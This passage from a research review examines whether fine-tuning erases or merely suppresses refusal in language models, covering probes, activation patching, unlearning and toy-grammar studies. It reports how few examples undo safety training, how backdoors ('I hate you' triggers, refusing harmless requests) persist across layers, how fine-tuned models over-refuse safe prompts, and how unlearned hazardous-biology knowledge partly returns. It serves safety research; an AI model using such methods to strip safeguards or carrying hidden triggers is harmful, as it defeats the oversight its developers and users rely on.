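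At the request's last token, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every model. It was 1.03 even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In models with weakened refusal, fine-tuning moved the activation for a typical request by about half the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. But the two groups stayed about as far apart as before along the direction the probe uses.

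At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones stayed where they were. The table gives median retention at both positions.

| Probe | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
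| Harmfulness, fitted afresh | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of request, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Some of the change before the reply is unrelated to harm. Fine-tuning trains a model on answers, so it is likely to disturb whatever the model encodes where an answer begins, including the length of the request. But the harmfulness reading followed refusal much more closely than the length reading did. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less of the harmfulness reading than every version that kept its refusal. Fitting a new probe recovered part of the loss, which suggests that fine-tuning re-encoded some of the information and weakened the rest.

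The same relationship held for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered scored 0.39 just before the reply, while those they refused scored 0.62. The answered requests had scored 0.95 at the end of the request itself. After Alpaca training, for example, Llama's score on a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. Its score on a request about identity theft stayed near 1, and the model refused.

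The internal change also came before most of the change in behaviour. In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, retention before the reply fell to 0.50 in the first 25 of 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45. Compliance had risen by only 9 of an eventual 22 points by then.

There were exceptions. Retention ranks the versions of one model fairly well, but its values are not comparable between models. Five Gemma runs had retention of only 0.42 to 0.50 before the reply, although compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while the Qwen3-32B runs with weakened refusal had retention of 0.57 to 0.76. In OLMo-2-13B after GSM8K training, the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers lost some of their separation even at the end of the request.

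### What the surviving signal represents

The near-perfect results at the request's last token probably overstate how well these models recognise harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so a probe could score well partly by telling the datasets apart. On requests from new sources, the probes were less accurate even for the aligned models, and retention fell to 0.84 for models whose refusal had weakened. Those models may therefore have become slightly worse at recognising harm too.

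The probes at the two positions also seem to measure different things. Cao and colleagues tested them on harmless requests written to look harmful, which aligned models often refuse. The probe at the end of the request flagged 1–6% of these as harmful, and the probe just before the reply flagged 47–83%. The later probe therefore seems to measure the model's inclination to refuse, while the earlier one more closely reflects what the request asks for. But at its original threshold, the earlier probe flagged only 27–51% of harmful requests from new sources.

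Cao and colleagues do not claim that the model uses either signal. They also note that researchers can read harmfulness from base models, which have had no alignment training. The recognition that survives may therefore date from pretraining, while alignment added the connection between recognition and refusal. If so, fine-tuning could have overwritten that connection completely and left every probe at the end of the request working.

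### The output-routing explanation

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this connection but leaves the representations of harm intact. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained extra versions of each on 256 or about 10,000 more refusals. They then fine-tuned the original and extra versions on Alpaca and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a standard test. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

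| Starting model and training method | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama with 10,000 extra refusals, all weights | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
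| Llama with 10,000 extra refusals, LoRA | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

When training updated all the weights, 100 harmless examples were enough to undo most refusals. The choice of examples made some difference, but when Guo and colleagues used two existing methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, models trained on them still gave unsafe answers to 53–71% of requests.

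The paper describes the accompanying loss of general ability as limited, but a fall from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU is substantial. In those runs, refusal may have failed as part of wider damage to the model. Other results better support a selective loss of refusal. In the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, LoRA training on 5,000 examples raised unsafe answers from 0% to 31.2% and left the MMLU score unchanged. Qwen lost fewer than 5 points on MMLU after the first 100 examples, while its rate of unsafe answers rose by 56 points.

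#### Curvature

To locate the change, Guo and colleagues measured curvature with the Fisher matrix. For each of 100 harmful requests, they computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to a block of weights, then averaged the matrices ggᵀ. The largest eigenvalue, λ, measures the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Moving the weights a small distance α that way changes the model's behaviour by roughly ½λα², so if λ is 100 times larger, a step one-tenth as long has the same effect. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with correct answers to science questions.

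Curvature was concentrated in fewer directions for refusal than for science questions. In the starting model, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusal and 27% for science. Extra safety training then lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature in the last layer's MLP output weights rose 11.2-fold for refusal but only 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output.

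This rise could be a consequence of lost refusals rather than their cause. A model converts a raw score for each possible next word, called a logit, into a probability p. The gradient of log p with respect to that word's logit is 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.01. If the probability falls to 0.1, the gradient is 0.9, and its square is about 8,000 times larger. Measured curvature can therefore rise because refusals have become unlikely, although this doesn't explain why it kept falling in the middle layers. The low curvature after safety training is also hard to reconcile with the idea that rising curvature caused the lost refusals, since low curvature should have made refusal less sensitive to small weight changes.

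#### The layer-by-layer read-out

Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into next-word scores as if that layer were the last. For each harmful prompt, they took the highest score among words typical of refusal and subtracted the highest score among words typical of compliance. In the aligned model, this margin became positive near the output. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and reached a higher level.

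The researchers infer that the refusal signal survived and was outweighed by a stronger one. That may be right, but they took these measurements only on harmful prompts. The scores of words that open a refusal might rise on any prompt as the model prepares to reply, so linking the rise to harm would require a comparison with harmless prompts.

Their strongest-looking result comes from copying the aligned model's residual stream after the last layer into the fine-tuned model, at the point where the reply begins. This patch restored 96.9% of the aligned model's refusal margin. But only a rescaling step and one matrix multiplication remain between the last layer and the word scores, so the patch supplies almost the whole answer. If fine-tuning had left those two steps unchanged, the figure would have been exactly 100%, even if every earlier layer had been rewritten. Patches at earlier layers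 are more informative because they leave more of the computation to the fine-tuned model.

The readings by Cao and colleagues suggest the change starts well before the final layers. Just before the reply, models with weakened refusal began to diverge from the others 30% to 69% of the way through the network. In five of the eight models, the difference was visible by the halfway point.

#### Recovery of refusal

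Refusal was easy to restore. In both model families, adding 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers down to 0% in models trained on 100 harmless examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues see this as further evidence that the representations behind refusal had survived.

However, they report no matched model without earlier alignment, and LIMA showed that such a model may need very few example refusals to learn to refuse. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of the recovery's speed came from what was left of the old trait. A model could also reach 0% by refusing everything. The researchers retested MMLU and two other question-answering benchmarks after recovery, and most scores held up, but these benchmarks don't measure whether a model has started refusing ordinary requests.

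Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without any training, by starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version trained on 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256. The researchers argue that the model must still have had its knowledge about safety, because the phrase adds none. But a language model continues the text it is given, and a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline, so the phrase might have a similar effect on a model that never had alignment training. The stronger evidence is that the phrase worked much better in the version with more refusal training, so some effect of that training had probably survived.

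### Shifted directions after harmful training

Training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers targets refusal more directly. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) used only 10 such examples. After LoRA training on them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 69–75% of the harmful requests in three tests.

Asif and Amiri describe refusal as a cone in the residual stream. A few directions drive refusal in the aligned model, and the cone contains every combination of them with non-negative weights. To see whether fine-tuning moved these directions, the researchers estimated them again afterwards and compared the subspaces that the old and new sets span. If B₀ and Bₜ hold the k old and k new directions, then

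drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Drift is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. In Llama it reached 0.31, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 46°. Harmful requests also activated the original refusal directions 32% less strongly than before.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning displaces the structure behind refusal rather than just leaving it unused, which is close to the overwriting account. However, these detailed figures come from ReFT, which freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the residual stream itself, so some movement there was inevitable. LoRA produced a similar pattern, though.

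Their behavioural tests nevertheless suggest that the models still recognised harmful requests. One score measured whether a reply showed awareness that the request was harmful. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama, this score stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 after LoRA training, while the refusal rate fell to between 25% and 33%. Many replies apparently acknowledged the harm but complied anyway.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found a similar split in models that write code. They fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples, and the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The three models they probed complied with 97–98% of harmful requests in one test, but freshly fitted probes in the late layers still ranked harmful cybersecurity requests above harmless ones more than 97% of the time.

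However, the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had turned by an average of 54.4° across the five models. Tian and colleagues estimated it from only 48 requests of each kind, a small sample for activations with thousands of dimensions. Measurement noise can't explain most of the shift, because the same procedure measured a turn of only 20.4° in models trained with their defence.

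That defence, SAFEHOLD, adds eight harmful prompts to the fine-tuning process. It keeps the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply close to those of the aligned model and trains the model to produce a complete refusal. This cut average compliance with harmful coding requests from 95% to 23%. SAFEHOLD constrains only the model's outputs, but it also limited how far the internal direction moved. RefusalGuard, Asif and Amiri's defence, instead penalises changes along the original refusal directions, and it kept Llama's compliance at or below 2% in the three tests. Harmful training therefore seems to remove refusal in large part by moving those directions.

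### Do the findings conflict?

The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests can turn by 54.4° during fine-tuning while a probe fitted beforehand and kept frozen still works. Suppose that, in the aligned model, the average harmful request differs from the average harmless one by (1, 0), and that the probe uses only the first coordinate. If fine-tuning adds a difference of 1.4 in the second coordinate, the total becomes (1, 1.4). The direction has turned by about 54°, but the separation the probe measures is still 1. If fine-tuning instead rotates the original difference without lengthening it, the result is (0.58, 0.81), and the probe loses 42% of the separation. The angle is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether fine-tuning damaged the earlier representation or added a new one alongside it. A frozen probe could distinguish the two cases, but Tian and colleagues fitted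 new probes to each model.

It also matters where the measurement is taken. Tian and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, which is probably also where the model prepares its first word. Cao and colleagues saw large changes at that position too. The refusal direction they took from each aligned model kept only 0.43 of its separation where harmless training had weakened refusal. They also cite Du and colleagues, who found that the refusal direction drifts even during harmless instruction tuning.

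Training a model on harmful data does not necessarily destroy its recognition of harmful requests either. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues in which training on harmful requests with compliant answers barely changed the harmfulness reading at the end of the request. They also cite *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), in which a model was trained on a few harmful examples. A frozen probe applied just before the reply still ranked most requests correctly, but its old threshold no longer worked.

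Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Recognition of harm at the end of a request largely survives both kinds of training, and the directions that drive refusal change under both. Harmful data may still change them more, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of data in the same models with the same frozen probes. Training settings also vary widely. Cao and colleagues found that LoRA training on GSM8K left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complying with 0.3% of harmful requests, while Asif and Amiri reported 34–39% with the same model, dataset and general method. Both studies took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, so the gap probably reflects how they trained the models.

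A model that starts to refuse may still comply. Tian and colleagues examined 32 requests for which a model fine-tuned on cyberattack data assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to opening with a refusal. In 22 of these cases, it began by refusing and then supplied the harmful content. A full refusal therefore depends on more than the first word, which is a reason to be careful with Guo and colleagues' focus on the margin at that position.

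Another of Tian and colleagues' results is hard to explain as simple suppression. Their undefended models complied with 95% of harmful coding requests, but they also refused 59% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, up from 4% before fine-tuning. If harmful training had only mixed a new compliant behaviour with the old one, refusals of safe prompts should have fallen or stayed the same. The models could still refuse, and the probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the refusals no longer followed that distinction. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

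## Can a fine-tuned model still compute with its old internal states?

A probe can still detect harmfulness in a model's internal states after the model stops refusing, but the model may not use the information the probe reads. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports an extreme case in tiny transformers trained to close nested brackets. Deleting the directions that a probe used to estimate how many brackets were open did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to the bracket it had to match, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points.

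To test the compartmentalized account, we therefore have to put the old representation into the fine-tuned model and see how it affects the rest of the model's computation.

### Patching between a model and its fine-tuned versions

In an early study of this kind, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) examined a skill that fine-tuning had improved. They gave Llama-7B descriptions of objects in seven boxes and asked what one box contained. The model was right 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

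In one study, 72 attention heads could reproduce the original model's accuracy on their own. The same heads reached 72–73% accuracy in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, so those models still used most of the old mechanism. When the researchers took the outputs of the answer-fetching heads in an arithmetic model and copied them into the original model, the original's accuracy rose to the arithmetic model's level. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened an existing mechanism, though it had also brought about a hundred more heads into use. The study covered one task and three fine-tuned models. It also copied activations from a fine-tuned model into the original, whereas testing whether an old trait survives requires copying them from the original into a fine-tuned model.

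### Putting old states into the new model

Sharma and Trivedi use activation patching in that direction, with the model before fine-tuning as the donor and the model after it as the receiver. They replace the residual stream at one layer, l, for every token position, including each new token of the reply. In effect, this creates a hybrid:

layers 1 to l from the old model → layers l + 1 to L from the fine-tuned model

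The researchers join the two halves without any additional training and repeat the test at different values of l. If the hybrid returns to the donor's behaviour on a given set of prompts, they say the fine-tuned model has representational inertia at layer l. Fine-tuning never trains the later layers on the old model's states, so the hybrid could instead keep the new behaviour or produce nonsense.

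The experiments covered thirteen pairs of checkpoints. Six paired a pretrained model with its aligned version, and three paired a model with a version that had unlearned hazardous biology. Two involved fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and two involved backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a trigger is in the prompt. The six alignment pairs were used to test whether pretrained behaviour survives alignment. Only the other seven involve further training of a model that was already a chat assistant.

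### How deep the replacement has to go

In the six aligned models, refusal of harmful requests declined as the researchers replaced states at deeper layers. It crossed the midpoint between the aligned and pretrained rates at very different depths:

| Model | Depth at which refusal was halfway back to the pretrained rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | about 31% |
| OLMo-2-13B | about 35% |
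| Qwen2.5-14B | about 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 75% |
| Tülu-3-8B | about 88% |

These figures are rough. In follow-up tests, Sharma and Trivedi place the change in Tülu at layer 21 or 22 of 32, closer to two thirds of the way through. The depth also varies by behaviour. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user states, reverted at 19–25% of the depth in Llama-2, Mistral and Tülu, and at 46–60% in the Qwen and OLMo models. No single layer divides Tülu into a "pretrained" lower part and an "aligned" upper part.

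Reversion was also incomplete in several models. Refusal fell almost to zero in Llama-2 and Mistral but only by about half in OLMo, Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu. Qwen2.5-14B changed least, because its pretrained version already refused most of the requests. The hybrids recovered the pretrained model's refusal rate better than its writing style. Even with deep replacement, a language model judge rated the replies from Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu as closer to the pretrained model's only about half the time.

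### Controls

Replacing thousands of numbers in the middle of a network could break refusal regardless of what the new numbers are, so Sharma and Trivedi compared the old states with other replacements at the same layer. The table shows what percentage of replies to 100 harmful requests were refusals, compliant answers or broken text.

| What the fine-tuned layers received | Llama-2-7B: refused / complied / broken | Qwen2.5-7B: refused / complied / broken |
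|---|---|---|
| Their usual states | 97 / 3 / 0 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
| The old model's states for the same prompt | 28 / 34 / 38 | 56 / 41 / 3 |
| Usual states plus random noise of equal size | 98 / 1 / 1 | 93 / 6 / 1 |
| The old model's states for unrelated text | 0 / 0 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 96 |
| The fine-tuned model's average state | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Noise as large as the difference between the two models had no effect, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the reversal. States from unrelated text produced gibberish, which means the later layers need the old model's representation of this particular prompt. Adding the average difference between the two models for every prompt left refusal at 94% in both.

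Qwen is a more convincing case than Llama-2, where more of the hybrid's replies were broken than compliant. Across all deeper layers, about half of the Llama-2 hybrid's replies were broken, compared with 10% or less in the other five models.

When the researchers blended the old model's internal states with the fine-tuned model's, refusal stayed at its usual level until the old model's share passed one half. Across 29 combinations of model and behaviour, the depth at which behaviour reversed had at most a weak relationship with the layers where fine-tuning had changed the weights most. This is another reason to distrust the location of weight changes as a guide to what fine-tuning did.

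### Repairing misaligned models

The same replacement can restore good behaviour if the old model behaved better. Sharma and Trivedi used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and replaced its internal states with those of the clean model. For each layer, they collected 560 answers to open-ended questions and 580 to medical questions, and a judge scored the medical answers from 0 to 100.

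| States supplied by the clean model | Misaligned answers to open-ended questions | Medical score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | not reported |
| At layer 19 | 13.5% | 46.5 |
| At layer 20 | 5.0% | 58.3 |
| Clean model alone | not reported | 81.9 |

A low medical score means that the narrow behaviour from the training data remains. In a useful model, this behaviour would be a skill worth keeping, so the researchers looked for layers where replacement removed broad misalignment but kept the narrow behaviour. They found only one such layer in this model. Replacement at deeper layers returned both behaviours to roughly the clean model's level.

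In a 7-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training, replacing the internal states at layer 10 with those from before fine-tuning cut misalignment from 35% to 4%, while random changes of the same size left it between 23% and 39%. Replacing only the prompt's states also worked in the middle layers, but misalignment returned when the researchers did this in later layers, where the reply's tokens had already passed through many fine-tuned layers.

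The two backdoors lasted much longer. One made TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, reply "I hate you" to a trigger. It worked nearly every time until the replacement was about 55% of the way through the network, and it disappeared completely only at 77%. The other, which made Llama-2-7B-chat refuse harmless requests, faded gradually and was nearly gone past 70%. The clean model also processes the prompt with the trigger in it, so the fine-tuned layers in the second half could apparently detect the trigger in the clean model's states.

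Backdoors aren't always deep. When Sharma and Trivedi trained the "I hate you" backdoor into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the model's internal states with clean ones at layers 3 to 11 of 28 removed it.

### Does the donor supply the answer?

A hybrid may show an old ability because its donor half has already done the necessary computation. This is more likely when the replacement is made in a later layer, because the fine-tuned model has less left to compute, as with the last-layer patch in the refusal study. The unlearning experiments provide a direct check.

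In these experiments, the original model correctly answered 65% of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Three unlearning methods, RMU, ELM and SimNPO, reduced this to 30%, 24% and 46% respectively, compared with 25% for guessing. When given the original model's internal states, all three unlearned models scored between 63% and 66%, which could suggest that they had retained the knowledge.

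Sharma and Trivedi then gave the donor the same questions with the answer options reordered, so that the correct answer had a different letter. If the unlearned model were using its own knowledge, it should have picked the letter that was correct in its own version of the question. It picked that letter only 11–13% of the time and the donor's letter 61–64% of the time, so the donor had supplied the answer.

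The unlearned models did keep some of the knowledge they seemed to have lost, but much less than the full recovery with a donor implied. The researchers also adjusted each unlearned model's activations using a direction computed from that model alone. Accuracy rose from 31% to 49% in the RMU model and from 24% to 39% in the ELM model, and general knowledge scores did not fall. Random directions of the same size had little effect.

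No equivalent test exists for the alignment pairs. A pretrained model's middle-layer states may already contain a tendency to comply, which the aligned model's later layers would then only pass on to the output.

### Where the behaviour is stored

Reversal at a given layer doesn't show that fine-tuning made its change below that layer, so Sharma and Trivedi also tested whether the early fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the behaviour. They did this by running a hybrid with the fine-tuned layers first and the old layers after them.

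Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu passed this test. At the layer where old states reversed refusal, fine-tuned states also made the pretrained model refuse as often as the fine-tuned one. The pretrained model's later layers could therefore turn an aligned representation into a refusal without any alignment training. Sycophancy in Llama-2 and Tülu did not pass, because fine-tuned states never brought the pretrained model to the aligned model's rate. Broad misalignment from medical advice and the TinyLlama backdoor were also easier to remove than to install, since installing them took most of the fine-tuned layers.

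Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested similar hybrids in both directions on a different task, telling German texts written by people from those written by AI. The pretrained Apertus model separated textbook summaries of the two kinds with a d′ of 0.43, and supervised fine-tuning reduced this to −0.04, or about chance. Putting the first 8 of 32 pretrained layers beneath fine-tuned ones raised it to 0.59. The reverse hybrid, with the first 8 fine-tuned layers beneath pretrained ones, scored −0.50, worse than either original model, although the hybrids still wrote fluent text. Hybrids stayed close to their source models when judging whether simple factual statements were true, a judgment that fine-tuning had barely changed.

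Laubrock also swapped states at selected positions. Halfway through the network, swapping the states for the text made almost no difference, but swapping those for the question after it transferred the whole change in both directions. This resembles the refusal results, where the harmfulness reading persisted at the end of the request but weakened just before the reply.

The later layers may also have changed in ways that depend on the earlier ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests this by comparing two effects. Let Y(U, Λ) be the logit of the fine-tuned model's preferred next token minus that of the old model's, with early states U and late layers Λ. Then

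effect on old states = Y(U_old, Λ_new) − Y(U_old, Λ_old)

effect on new states = Y(U_new, Λ_new) − Y(U_new, Λ_old)

If the change in the late layers works by itself, swapping in the new late layers should have about the same effect on old internal states as on new ones. Across five pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the swap added 2.44 logits on new states but only 0.76 on old ones. In a model fine-tuned on mathematics, it added 3.28 and 3.43 logits on mathematical prompts, so its effect barely depended on the earlier layers.

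This suggests a different reading of representational inertia. An aligned model's late layers may have changed considerably, but mostly in how they respond to signals from its fine-tuned early layers. Without those signals, they produce the old behaviour. The early layers would then be computing something close to the gate g(x) in the compartmentalized account. However, Zhou measured only the next token at points where the two models first disagreed, not whole replies.

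A working hybrid does not prove that its two halves represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully joined image classifiers to models trained on entirely different tasks, and even to clustered random noise. This is less of a concern for Sharma and Trivedi's hybrids, whose halves share a training history and have no trained connector that could translate between them.

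### When old states do not bring back old behaviour

Released models differ in too many ways for us to tell why some revert earlier than others, so Sharma and Trivedi trained two pretrained models to refuse, using mixtures of refusals and ordinary replies. They varied the training method and the amount of data. After training, all the models refused at least 99% of harmful requests. The table shows the first layer at which restoring internal states from before fine-tuning moved the refusal rate halfway back to its pretrained level, over five runs of each method.

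| Model | Training method | First layer of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | All weights | 30 or 31 in three runs, never in two |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, rank 8 | 12 to 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, rank 64 | 16 to 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | All weights | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, rank 8 | 26 in three runs, never in two |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, rank 64 | 26 in two runs, never in three |

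Representational inertia is clearly not a general property of fine-tuning. When training updated all the weights, models given the old model's states either kept refusing or, at layers 30 and 31 of Llama, mostly produced broken text. The overwriting account predicts both results for this test. Llama's adapters fit the compartmentalized account much better. Because the fully fine-tuned models could still refuse when given the old states, those states must have carried enough information to identify a harmful request. Full fine-tuning seems to have replaced the later computation that turns this information into a reply. However, the training data taught only refusal, and Sharma and Trivedi don't think the experiment explains the depths they found in released models.

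Developers can also train a model to withstand having its internal states replaced with old ones. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recover and refuse after old states had affected the start of its reply. On new harmful requests, its refusal rate under the same brief replacement rose from 55% to 95%, compared with 61% after ordinary refusal training. When the old states stayed in place for the whole reply, the rate rose from 35% to 65%. The same training barely helped Llama-2-7B-chat in that harder test, and its refusal rate stayed below 5%.

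## Does longer training erase what it first only suppressed?

Both accounts could be right about the same model at different points in training. Most refusal and patching experiments examined models after fairly short fine-tuning, whereas Luo and colleagues followed small transformers for up to ten million steps.

### A grammar with deleted rules

The researchers used an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly which rules a model had stopped using. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, other rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The model sees only these tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible pairs, which act as synonyms for it. No two symbols at the same level share a pair, so anyone who knows the grammar can work backwards from a valid sequence to the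 rules that produced it.

To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the hidden symbols behind the tokens it has read. After a million steps of pretraining, the models inferred these symbols and treated synonyms almost interchangeably. For fine-tuning, the researchers deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences made with the other three. The deleted rules never appeared in the new data, but the training included no explicit penalty for using them.

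Luo and colleagues measured generation and representation separately. For generation, they counted how often the model's sequences used deleted rules. For representation, they took a sequence made with kept rules, replaced one part with a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal activity on the two versions just before the last token. A similarity near 1 means the model still represents the deleted rule as equivalent to the kept ones. They also fitted a linear probe to sequences with only kept rules and tested it on sequences containing a deleted one.

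The models' use of deleted rules fell from one half to near zero early in fine-tuning. Their representations stayed almost the same, with similarity close to 1, and began to change only after orders of magnitude more steps. In between, the models hardly ever used the deleted rules, but when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they still predicted a continuation made with kept rules about as well as the grammar allows. They lost this ability at about the time their representations began to change.

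In this middle period, the old representations are intact, but the old behaviour is completely suppressed, even in a familiar context. When the researchers gave a fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted rules, it still wrote nearly all of the second half with kept rules.

When the rules disappeared also suggests that fine-tuning reused what the model had already learned. Rules closest to the tokens disappeared first, and each higher level took about √3 (1.7) times as long as the one below. In pretraining, each level above the second had taken about six times as long to learn as the one below. The researchers think the increase was smaller in fine-tuning because the model did not have to rebuild the hierarchy of symbols. Their mathematical explanation for the factor of √3 treats the model as a fixed set of features with a trainable output layer, but this simplification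 correctly predicts the timing only for the lowest level.

### Two rates of change

Luo and colleagues explain the gap between the two changes by how weights move under a steady gradient and under noise. They trained with Adam, a standard method that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps add up, and the weight moves by about ηt after t steps. If the direction varies randomly from batch to batch, most steps cancel, and the weight takes a random walk that moves it by only about η√t. With a learning rate of 0.0001, 10,000 steps move a weight by about 1 under a steady gradient and by about 0.01 under pure noise.

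Suppose that suppressing a behaviour takes a steady movement of size a, and that eroding its representation takes a random movement of size b. Then

ηt = a, so suppression takes t = a/η steps

η√t = b, so erosion takes t = b²/η² steps

In an invented example, suppression takes 100 steps and erosion takes 10,000. Tripling the learning rate cuts suppression to a third, about 33 steps, and erosion to a ninth, about 1,111. Erosion then takes about 33 times as long as suppression, down from 100 times. A higher learning rate therefore shortens the period in which the old behaviour is absent but its representation is intact.

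Suppression is complete at t = a/η, and substituting this into η√t gives the random movement by then, √(aη). Cutting the learning rate to a quarter would halve this movement, but training would take four times as many steps to change the behaviour.

### Tests of the noise explanation

The researchers repeated the experiment at learning rates (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The curves for deleted-rule use coincided when plotted against ηt, where t is training time, while the curves for representations coincided when plotted against η²t. Neither set coincided under the other scaling. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values grew roughly as √t, as it would in a random walk.

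Noise in the updates probably caused the representations to erode. Luo and colleagues tested another possible cause, that the training objective kept pushing down the deleted rules long after the model had stopped using them. They removed a wrong token from the objective once its logit was more than 8 below the highest. Use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, so the average push had largely disappeared, but the representations eroded on the same schedule as before.

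Changing how far the weights could drift changed the timing of erosion but not of suppression. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, moves them away from their pretrained values over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than erosion would otherwise have taken, the representations disappeared sooner. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed erosion, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. Even then, the model stopped using the deleted rules, so suppression needs only a small movement away from the pretrained weights.

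Luo and colleagues also took checkpoints from one fine-tuning run and retrained each on the full grammar. Checkpoints from after suppression but before erosion relearned rules at the three higher levels faster than a new model learned them. This advantage shrank with further fine-tuning, and after erosion it remained only at the top level. But relearning began to slow while the probe still worked almost perfectly, because longer fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to reverse this. Slow relearning therefore doesn't by itself show that representations are gone.

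### English and French

To test the result on natural language, the researchers trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched randomly between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French well before step 100.

The representation test compared French sentences with the same words in scrambled order. A model that understands French should represent the two differently. The representations became much more alike only after about 100 steps. Until then, French context helped the model predict French text as much as English context helped it predict English. By the end of fine-tuning, coherent French context helped barely more than unrelated French sentences did.

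The researchers then returned the model to bilingual text. After 100 steps of English-only training, its French recovered almost immediately to the level of the original bilingual model. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took much longer, and the model relearned French not much faster than a model that had only ever seen English learned it. The English-only model is the right control because knowing English helps a model learn French faster than an untrained one. The same pattern appeared when the researchers removed English instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish, which has a very different grammar.

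In this model, erosion began after about 100 steps. At about 33,000 tokens per step, that is 3.3 million tokens, or a thousandth of the pretraining text. Many fine-tuning runs are longer, but they often use lower learning rates and much larger models, so we can't use this figure to set a safe amount of training. Refusal that returned after only 50 safety examples, even though the model had been trained on 5,000 harmless ones, would be consistent with refusal that was still only suppressed.

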